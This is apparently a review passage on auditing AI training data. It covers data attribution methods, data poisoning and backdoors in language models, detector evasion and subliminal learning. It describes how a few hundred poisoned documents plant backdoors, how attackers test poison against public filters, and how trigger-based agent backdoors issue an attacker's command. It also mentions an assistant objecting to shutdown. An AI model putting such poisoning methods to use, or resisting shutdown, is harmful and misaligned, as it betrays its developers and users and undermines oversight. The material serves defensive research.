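| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
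| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses the size of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Even the close predictions overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried values of k from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which value to pick. The researchers also used only datasets in which every example taught the preference, and left mixtures with normal data for later work.

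Other studies support the idea that activations hold information that a description lacks. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the values' activations, but only 0.05 with the similarity between their written descriptions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that the closer a question is to the training data in the model's activations, the more misaligned the answer tends to be after training. The average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73. Once someone knows that the data is harmful, this distance helps predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

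### Screening data and clearing a model

A forecast with an AUROC of 0.8 is useful to a developer choosing between datasets, because it can help them decide which datasets to drop or which failures to test for most carefully.

Clearing a model without testing it requires a much more accurate forecast. In the benchmark's final test, failures emerged in about 22 of every 100 cases. If the forecaster's 69.7% accuracy is the same whether or not the failure emerges, it would clear about 61 cases, and the failure would emerge in about 7 of them. It would also raise about 24 false alarms. Each dataset has to be cleared for 16 failures, so a developer who relied on the forecast alone would often miss at least one.

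The forecaster also depends on checking outputs, because it learned from 2,336 results that each required someone to fine-tune a model and test what it did. Those results all come from supervised fine-tuning, mostly on 1,000 examples, so they provide little evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens or about reinforcement learning.

The forecaster also predicts only the behaviors people ask about. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to answer as if it were the 19th century. None of the benchmark's 16 failure modes covers that behavior, and an auditor reading a list of bird names would have had little reason to ask about it.

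## Can data attribution find the training examples behind a wrong output?

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. An auditor can use it after a behaviour appears, such as when a model fine-tuned on old bird names starts answering as if it were the 19th century, without having to predict the data's effect in advance. If the estimates are good, a developer can remove the responsible examples, retrain the model and expect the behaviour to go away.

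### Leaving one example out

The ideal quantity compares two models. One learns from the full dataset D, the other from D without a single example z, and everything else about the training stays the same. Let m(f) be a number that measures the output in question, such as the spam score that a filter f gives to a job offer. The leave-one-out influence of z is

m(T(D without z, L, A, r)) − m(T(D, L, A, r))

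Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this the gold-standard definition in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, but say it is infeasible to compute because it takes a new training run for every example. The 1999 spam collection would need 4,602 runs, which is manageable for a small filter. A language model has billions of training passages, and a single run can cost millions of dollars.

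Even a complete set of these numbers could mislead. Suppose 50 emails all teach a filter that a message without "george" is probably spam. Removing any one of them leaves 49, so each has an influence near zero, although together they caused the mistake. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. The random choices r can also change the output more than one example does. When *LoRIF* (2026) measured the true effect of removing each of 50 examples from GPT-2's training, it gave each pair of runs the same starting weights and batches, and still averaged over several random starts.

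### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied a technique from statistics to machine learning. The technique estimates how leaving out one training example would change a model's predictions, without retraining the model.

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n examples, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). At the minimum, the slope of J is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, and the slope has to be zero at the new minimum as well. There, the slope of J is roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The extra term contributes roughly ε∇L(z, θ̂), where ∇ means the gradient, or slope with respect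 to every parameter. So

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the output m gives the estimate:

change in m ≈ (1/n) · ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on z, is large when the model fits z badly, which is why outliers can have so much influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If moving the parameters to lower the loss on z would sharply raise the loss on other examples, those examples hold the parameters in place, and removing z changes little. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The gradient of m shows which parameter changes affect this particular output.

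A toy filter with one parameter, θ, shows the arithmetic. It predicts an email's annoyance rating as θ times the number of exclamation marks, and its loss is half the squared error. In its training data, email A has one exclamation mark and its recipient rated it 4. Email B, the only other example, has three and was rated 2. The best fit is θ = 1, which predicts 1 for A and 3 for B. The loss gradients are 1 × (1 − 4) = −3 for A and 3 × (3 − 2) = 3 for B, and the Hessian is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5.

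A new email arrives with two exclamation marks. The filter predicts 2, but the recipient doesn't mind the email and rates it 0. The prediction is 2θ, so its gradient is 2. Removing A would change the prediction by an estimated ½ × 2 × ⅕ × (−3) = −0.6, and removing B would change it by an estimated +0.6.

| Email removed | Estimated new prediction | Prediction after actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
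| A | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| B | 2.6 | 8 |

The formula correctly identifies A as the email that made the prediction too high, and its estimate of A's effect is nearly right. Its estimate for B is off by a factor of ten, because B, with its three exclamation marks, contributes nine tenths of the Hessian, and the formula keeps that contribution even when estimating the effect of removing B. One example rarely has that much weight in a large dataset. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took a test image that the classifier got wrong, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained the classifier each time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

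They also found training images of a 7 that made a similar classifier less likely to recognise another 7, because the two looked very different to the model. A search limited to similar or mislabelled images would have missed them.

### EK-FAC

A language model's Hessian is hard to work with. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. It may also have no inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and because many different parameter settings fit the data equally well.

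Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, got around this with an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works as follows:

1. Replace H with a related matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists.
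2. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring how layers interact.
3. Approximate each layer's part of G by combining two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the error signals at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two million entries stand in for a trillion.
4. Use the small matrices to find a set of independent directions, then measure the curvature along each one directly. This is the eigenvalue correction.
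5. Apply the inverse by dividing the gradient's component along each direction by the curvature there plus λ.

The auditor needs to compute the result only once for each output under investigation, and can then compare it with the gradient of any training passage. Calculating those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus. For some outputs, they first shortlisted the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output.

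In one output, an assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the output, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal is lonely and the crew has to leave. That scene seems a plausible source for the behaviour, though the assistant had been fine-tuned and the calculation covered only pretraining. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence usually spreads over many passages, so an auditor should not expect to trace an output to just a few.

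EK-FAC also estimates something narrower than the leave-one-out effect. It estimates how the finished model would change if it were trained slightly on one more example while being kept close to its current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions poorly predict the effects of retraining neural networks, and they checked EK-FAC only against the narrower target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

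### Datamodels and probes

Datamodels estimate the effect of data by actually retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the output m each time, and fit a simple formula that predicts m from the list of included examples:

m(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ · [1 if example i is in subset S, otherwise 0]

The fitted weight wᵢ estimates the contribution of example i. Each subset leaves out many examples at once, so a datamodel can detect effects that removing any single example would not show. Fitting one takes too much compute for large models, but researchers can use the same kind of retraining to evaluate methods that need less compute. They can check whether a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets.

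Probe methods need neither retraining nor a Hessian. A researcher collects some answers that show a behaviour and some that don't, records the model's activations for both, and takes the difference as a direction v. Each training example then gets a score for how far its own activations a(z) point that way:

score(z) = v · a(z)

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this score from the influence function. It replaces the output m with the activation along v, then drops the inverse Hessian and the terms that relate one input's effect on the parameters to another's. These changes make scoring about 20 times faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to fit the Hessian.

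Dropping the Hessian ignores how much the other training data limits the change in the model when an example is removed, so a probe score measures how closely an example resembles a behaviour, not the effect of removing that example. Kowal and colleagues found that probe scores identified harmful examples well when the data resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did. The fastest version sometimes failed completely on data very different from the test questions, such as faulty solutions to school maths problems.

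### Disagreement between methods

Two attribution methods may give an auditor unrelated lists of training examples for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, with each method ranking the same 1,000 documents. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (a separate model's numerical summaries of each text), or shared words. The rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from embedding methods.

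Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier task, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Methods in the same family often predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy. Between families, only embeddings and shared words predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so their results can't show which family is closest to the truth. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives the answer they want. A company facing a copyright claim, for instance, would have an obvious reason to do this.

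### Errors in following the training run

Trajectory methods do not assume that training reached a minimum. They use the log of a training run to estimate how leaving an example out of one step would have affected all the later steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these estimates with the results of actually retraining without the example.

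The largest correctable error arose because existing methods assume the simplest training algorithm, in which each step follows only the current gradient. Developers nearly always use AdamW, whose steps also depend on past gradients. Correcting for this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 in its best setting.

The remaining error depended mostly on how the developer had trained the model. The methods treat each training step as linear, so their estimates get worse as the steps get larger. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and the largest that Deng and colleagues tested, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.67 at the smallest step size in the study but only 0.28 at the largest. Errors also build up over later steps, so the methods are least reliable for tracing an output to examples the model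 saw early, such as those at the beginning of pretraining.

### A similar document need not be the source

In a test built by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) in *DataDignity*, searching the training data for text similar to an output often fails to find the output's source. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine other models on the articles. Each article had an "anti-document", which kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. An anti-document about an invented battle might describe the same battle and generals but give a different date.

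The researchers then questioned the models and tried to trace each answer to the article that supported it. Even when they chose the best of 11 search methods for each model and style of question, a true source appeared in the top ten only 37.3% of the time. A ranking model they had trained to reject anti-documents placed one there 52.2% of the time. Its success rate was 77.2% for plain questions but 17.7% for indirect ones. They caution that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused an answer. Proving causation would require training a model without the document.

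### Removing the blamed examples and training again

In a filter-and-retrain test, a developer removes the examples blamed for a behaviour, retrains the model, and checks whether the behaviour goes away. The test also gets around a problem that Berdoz and colleagues describe: open-ended text has no answer key for attribution, because a single sentence can combine facts and style from many sources.

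Berdoz and colleagues ran a small retraining test of their own attribution method, which adjusts one copy of a model towards a generated passage and another away from it, then scores each training excerpt by how differently the two copies predict it. They trained a small model on old books and generated four passages. For each passage, they removed up to 100 of the highest-scoring excerpts (0.6% of the data) and retrained from scratch. The retrained models predicted the passages less well, and the drop was larger than when simple word matching had chosen the excerpts. However, four passages are very few, and in a test on Wikipedia text that needed less compute, word matching was better than their method at finding the single most influential excerpt.

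Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, reports the most encouraging result on a real dataset. It examines a flaw that nobody had planted in Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the bare request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

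Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying, and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers to get a probe direction. They then computed the activation difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

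Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest and repeating the preference training cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language-model judge cut it by less, though both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals tested. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

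Switching the labels on the 30,000 pairs, so that the refusal became the accepted answer, cut the behaviour by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri take this as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. It is weaker evidence than the removal result that the original pairs caused the behaviour, because training on switched pairs teaches the model to refuse and would probably reduce the behaviour somewhat even if the original labels had done no harm. The largest drop, 84%, came from discarding everything written by four of the 20 language models that produced the data. This was possible only because someone had recorded which model wrote each answer, although that record could not have revealed the behaviour.

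### When removal does no better than chance

A 2026 experiment on Olmo 3 gave a much less encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, a small sample of its real fine-tuning data, and identified behaviours that became more common. These included telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold text and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples using four methods: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

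For most behaviours, removing the training examples that data attribution identified worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the main exception. The researchers also trained a model only on coding problems, and most of the behaviours still appeared.

They suspect that the fine-tuning examples did not teach these behaviours. Olmo 3 had already seen conversations with assistants in the middle stage of its training, and almost any fine-tuning may bring out what it learned there. When they had the model from before fine-tuning continue the beginning of an assistant's answer, it showed most of the behaviours too. If they are right, the attribution methods were ranking examples in the wrong dataset. An auditor who has access only to the fine-tuning data could make the same mistake without knowing it.

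To check that their methods could work at all, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment in 18.72% of test answers. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
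| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC, the method with the most mathematics behind it, barely beat chance. It removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed doesn't determine how much misalignment remains. The judge, which read and scored each example, did best because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. Someone who read the data before training could have removed that advice without any attribution.

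The result for bold text is the least certain part of the Olmo 3 experiment. The researchers reported that stripping bold formatting from training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. A reader who repeated part of the work with Claude's help found that stripping did reduce it if it covered the right examples and not just the coding ones. The reader also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader's test was quick and may have used different questions. But if the higher figure is right, fine-tuning had a smaller effect on bold text than the original figure implies, so there is less to explain.

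### Some bad examples matter more than others

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on a dataset in which every example was bad. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, repeating each version 12 times to average out random variation.

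Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference to the rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore help identify which examples matter, more than the planted test on financial advice would suggest. By contrast, removing the examples that a commercial-style safety filter rated most harmful did not change the rate significantly.

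Still, a drop from 45 to 40% leaves a badly misaligned model. Paulo and colleagues also found that training on just 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The bad advice is highly redundant, like the 50 emails about "george", so a developer who removes the worst fifth still leaves enough to misalign the model.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores computed on a Qwen or Llama model were less useful for cleaning Olmo's data than Olmo's own scores. For career and education advice, scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. So a developer can't reliably clean a dataset with one model's scores and reuse it for every later model. The researchers also couldn't explain what made an example influential. Overconfident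 and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

Filtering can work better when most of the data is good. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on only the 5% of examples that a probe rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them. It also lowered a judge's harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100, a small absolute gain because the score was already low.

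### Somebody has to notice the error first

Every attribution formula contains m, the output to explain. An influence function can be computed only for a specific measured behaviour of a model, and the formula doesn't show whether that behaviour is good or bad. In the toy example, email A was to blame only because a recipient had rated the new email 0. If the recipient had rated it 4, the prediction of 2 would have been too low, and email B would have been to blame by the same calculation.

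In the studies of language models, that judgement comes from checking the model's outputs. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model rate how well aligned each answer was. They used those ratings directly to compute the gradient of m. Xiao and Aranguri started with a behaviour they already knew was harmful and built their probe from prompts on which they had seen the model switch from refusing to complying.

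Probes come closest to avoiding this requirement, because a developer can score data with the original model before fine-tuning it. But the developer still has to decide which behaviour to look for and supply examples of it. The score is also only a forecast of the data's effect, so it can be wrong.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find problems without naming them in advance. They ran ordinary user prompts through the model as it was before and after preference training, then grouped prompts and training pairs with similar changes in activations. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The method could help an auditor notice things nobody had thought to test for, though the researchers don't claim it would have found the formatting flaw by itself. It also requires running the model, and a person has to judge whether the change in each group is bad.

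Retraining on edited data can have effects that the developer did not intend, so the retrained model needs checking too. Xiao and Aranguri made their model refuse more harmful requests by switching the labels, but when they tested it on other tasks, they found that it had also become slightly worse at mathematics.

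## How likely is an audit to find deliberately poisoned examples?

An auditor can use data attribution only after somebody notices a bad output, and a person who tampers with the training data can ensure that few people do. Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to change what the model learns. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a spammer might want a filter that sorts mail normally but lets through any message containing a certain odd phrase. Tests on ordinary mail would probably miss this, but an auditor might still hope to find the poisoned examples before training.

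### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

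The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Similarly, raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which does little harm, because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the model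 on clean text.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that a backdoor can survive that training. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a kind of ordinary text that a user's request might contain. On 92.7% of test requests with the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

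This took far more than 250 documents, though. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly half a million documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the success rate was 1.4%.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies in fine-tuning too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple backdoor, and an auditor can't treat it as a general threshold.

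It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable after later training. They were in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite with poison that made models favour one company over another. About 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 709 million.

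### Reading a sample

Suppose a collection of N documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor reads n documents chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a probability of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so

Pr[the sample contains at least one] ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰

If the training set has a billion documents and the auditor reads a million of them, the chance of finding a poisoned one is 22%. Raising it to 95% takes about 12 million documents. At one document a minute, that is 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every poisoned document they see.

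Even then, the 12 million documents would contain only about three of the 250 poisoned ones. The auditor would learn that somebody had tampered with the data and could search for similar documents, but the other 247 or so would still be in the training data.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If one document in a thousand has a fault, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty document.

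### Scanning everything

A developer can control recognisable poison by using a program to scan every document. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. On average it misses 2.5 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. It also flags a million good documents, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. But the developer can discard everything flagged without reviewing it and lose only 0.1% of the data.

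An attacker can respond by planting more documents, and would need about 25,000 to get 250 past this classifier. Many would also be lost for other reasons before training. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on public web pages, then followed the text through the kind of crawling and cleaning that produced the Olmo 3 pretraining data. They estimated that 0.13% of attempts would reach the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. If the classifier also removed 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would need about 19 million attempts.

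About 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived the ordinary cleaning steps, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so these steps didn't single out the poisoned pages. The filters remove badly written or repetitive pages, and a planted comment can be well written and not repetitive.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. Their results for the agent backdoor support this. A filter that removed 99.5% of the half million poisoned documents would leave 2,500, and the attack still occasionally worked with that many.

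### Poison with correct labels

The 99% figure depends on poisoned examples looking wrong in some way, as they did in early attacks on image classifiers. An attacker would take pictures of various things, add a small pattern to each and label them all "bird", so that the classifier learned to output "bird" whenever the pattern appeared.

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000. They then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted pictures to find the least plausible labels. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious pictures were poisoned, and their labels were obviously wrong. A random 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned picture on average.

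In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a spam filter as an example. A retailer who wants the filter to block a competitor's email could add examples to the filter's training data by emailing people whose mail goes into the dataset. Those people would label the retailer's emails honestly, so the careful labelling that makes the 1999 collection trustworthy would not protect against this attack.

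In their experiments, they altered a picture of a dog so slightly that people still saw the same dog, but the classifier's internal representation of it closely matched its representation of a particular picture of a fish. After training on the altered picture, correctly labelled "dog", the classifier classified the fish as a dog. One altered picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target picture, and accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2% on average.

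That was an easy case for the attacker because the researchers retrained only the classifier's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than training pictures. When they retrained every layer of another classifier, the attack needed about 50 altered pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors. Adding the pattern to correctly labelled images of birds had little effect, because the classifier could recognise the birds without it. When the researchers also made the birds slightly harder to recognise, the classifier came to rely on the pattern. An auditor could check every label in such a dataset and find no errors.

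### What detectors catch

Other detectors look for statistical oddities. One common filter flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter on fine-tuning data with false alarms capped at 5%. It caught 2.8% of one kind of poison and none of another, so flagging examples at random would have caught more. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a similar test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of the filter found none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones.

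Results can be better for captioned images. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 attacks, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%. The *TraceGuard* filter also flagged 5.4% of clean examples, which would be 54 million in a collection of a billion. By discarding those, the developer would lose much more data than the 0.1% in the calculation above.

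False alarms also make it hard to tell whether a dataset contains any poison. According to *GradSentry* (2026), two existing detectors that sort examples into groups flagged many examples in clean datasets. An auditor who didn't know the datasets were clean could have concluded that somebody had tampered with them.

Influence functions can also be used to detect poison, on the theory that poisoned examples must have an unusually large effect on the model. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned models to summarise documents, using data in which 2.5 to 50% of the examples were poisoned. Some of the poisoned summaries reversed the tone of the original. The most influential fifth of the data contained 87 to 89% of the poison. They then checked for specific kinds of damage, such as toxic language or altered facts, and 85 to 92% of the examples that the whole procedure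 flagged were poisoned.

These are good results for a small dataset with a lot of poison. In a collection of a billion documents, the most influential fifth would be 200 million. The second check works only for kinds of damage that somebody has thought of. Like other attribution methods, this one works only after training.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, Li (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 50,000 examples, about 1,000 of them poisoned, and flagged 653 using influence scores. Only 23 of the 653 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Yet when Li removed all 653 and retrained the model, it behaved almost as if there had been no poison. Li's explanation is that most examples have very little influence, so removing a few important ones is enough.

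That may be right, but Li doesn't compare the result with removing 653 examples at random. The poison had also done little overall, raising the model's share of positive verdicts from 62.1% to 64.4% across 32 tasks. Li calculated influence on test cases chosen because they were full of the trigger phrase, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do. In a second experiment, on maths problems, 15 of the top 100 flagged examples were poisoned, and removing all 100 eliminated the planted behaviour.

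### Accidents and attackers

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes careless curation from deliberate contamination. Its example of carelessness is a company that wants politically balanced news articles for fine-tuning but ends up with too many from one side. This can still bias the model, but nobody is trying to get those articles past an auditor, so a check that caught the problem in last year's data will probably catch it in this year's.

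If attackers know which check an audit uses, they can test poisoned examples against it and plant only those that pass. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with any filter whose code is public. A 99% catch rate on known poisoned examples is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will catch the next attack.

How much the attacker gains varies. When Thota and Nilizadeh tested their method on poison designed to evade it, the share of poisoned cases they could repair fell only from about 85% to between 78 and 82%. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers tested two filters, one that looks for unusual word counts and one that uses a language model to review the data. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor, with false-alarm rates of 0 and 6%. Each caught less than 6% of the new poison, even when the researchers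 told the language model the attack's method and target. The filters flagged clean data about as often.

The new poison consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers that made a model favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. After the fully informed language model had removed everything it found suspicious, GPT-4.1 trained on the rest still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human readers could spot the poison. In most of their experiments every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it depended on the number of poisoned examples. An attacker would therefore need to control a large part of a fine-tuning dataset.

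Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Much of that advantage comes from questioning the model. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a language-model judge flagged something odd in every test of the simple attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions were much less effective against a version of the attack that used a trigger.

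Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's commands before it runs, since nobody can guarantee clean data. Whoever sets up the check doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attack can't do harm until the agent issues the command.

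## Can a dataset teach something that none of its examples shows?

The poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* was hard to filter because nobody had written a message into it. Draganov and colleagues had only told the model that generated the data to favour their chosen target. Faint associations with the target survived their filters, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) point out in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, so a more careful reader might still have noticed them. An earlier experiment used lists of numbers, which give a reader almost nothing to notice.

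### Owls in a list of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. A student model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, though the data does not show the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. A researcher gives a model, the teacher, a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
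2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. The researcher asks the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Gisler and colleagues report that the student in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations. An auditor could confirm which model wrote every list and that no list contains forbidden content, and still have no reason to expect the student to like owls or behave badly.

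Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that movement and δ is

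δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The input can be about owls, numbers or anything else, as long as the two models respond to it slightly differently. If the models started from different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer Jδ and the argument fails.

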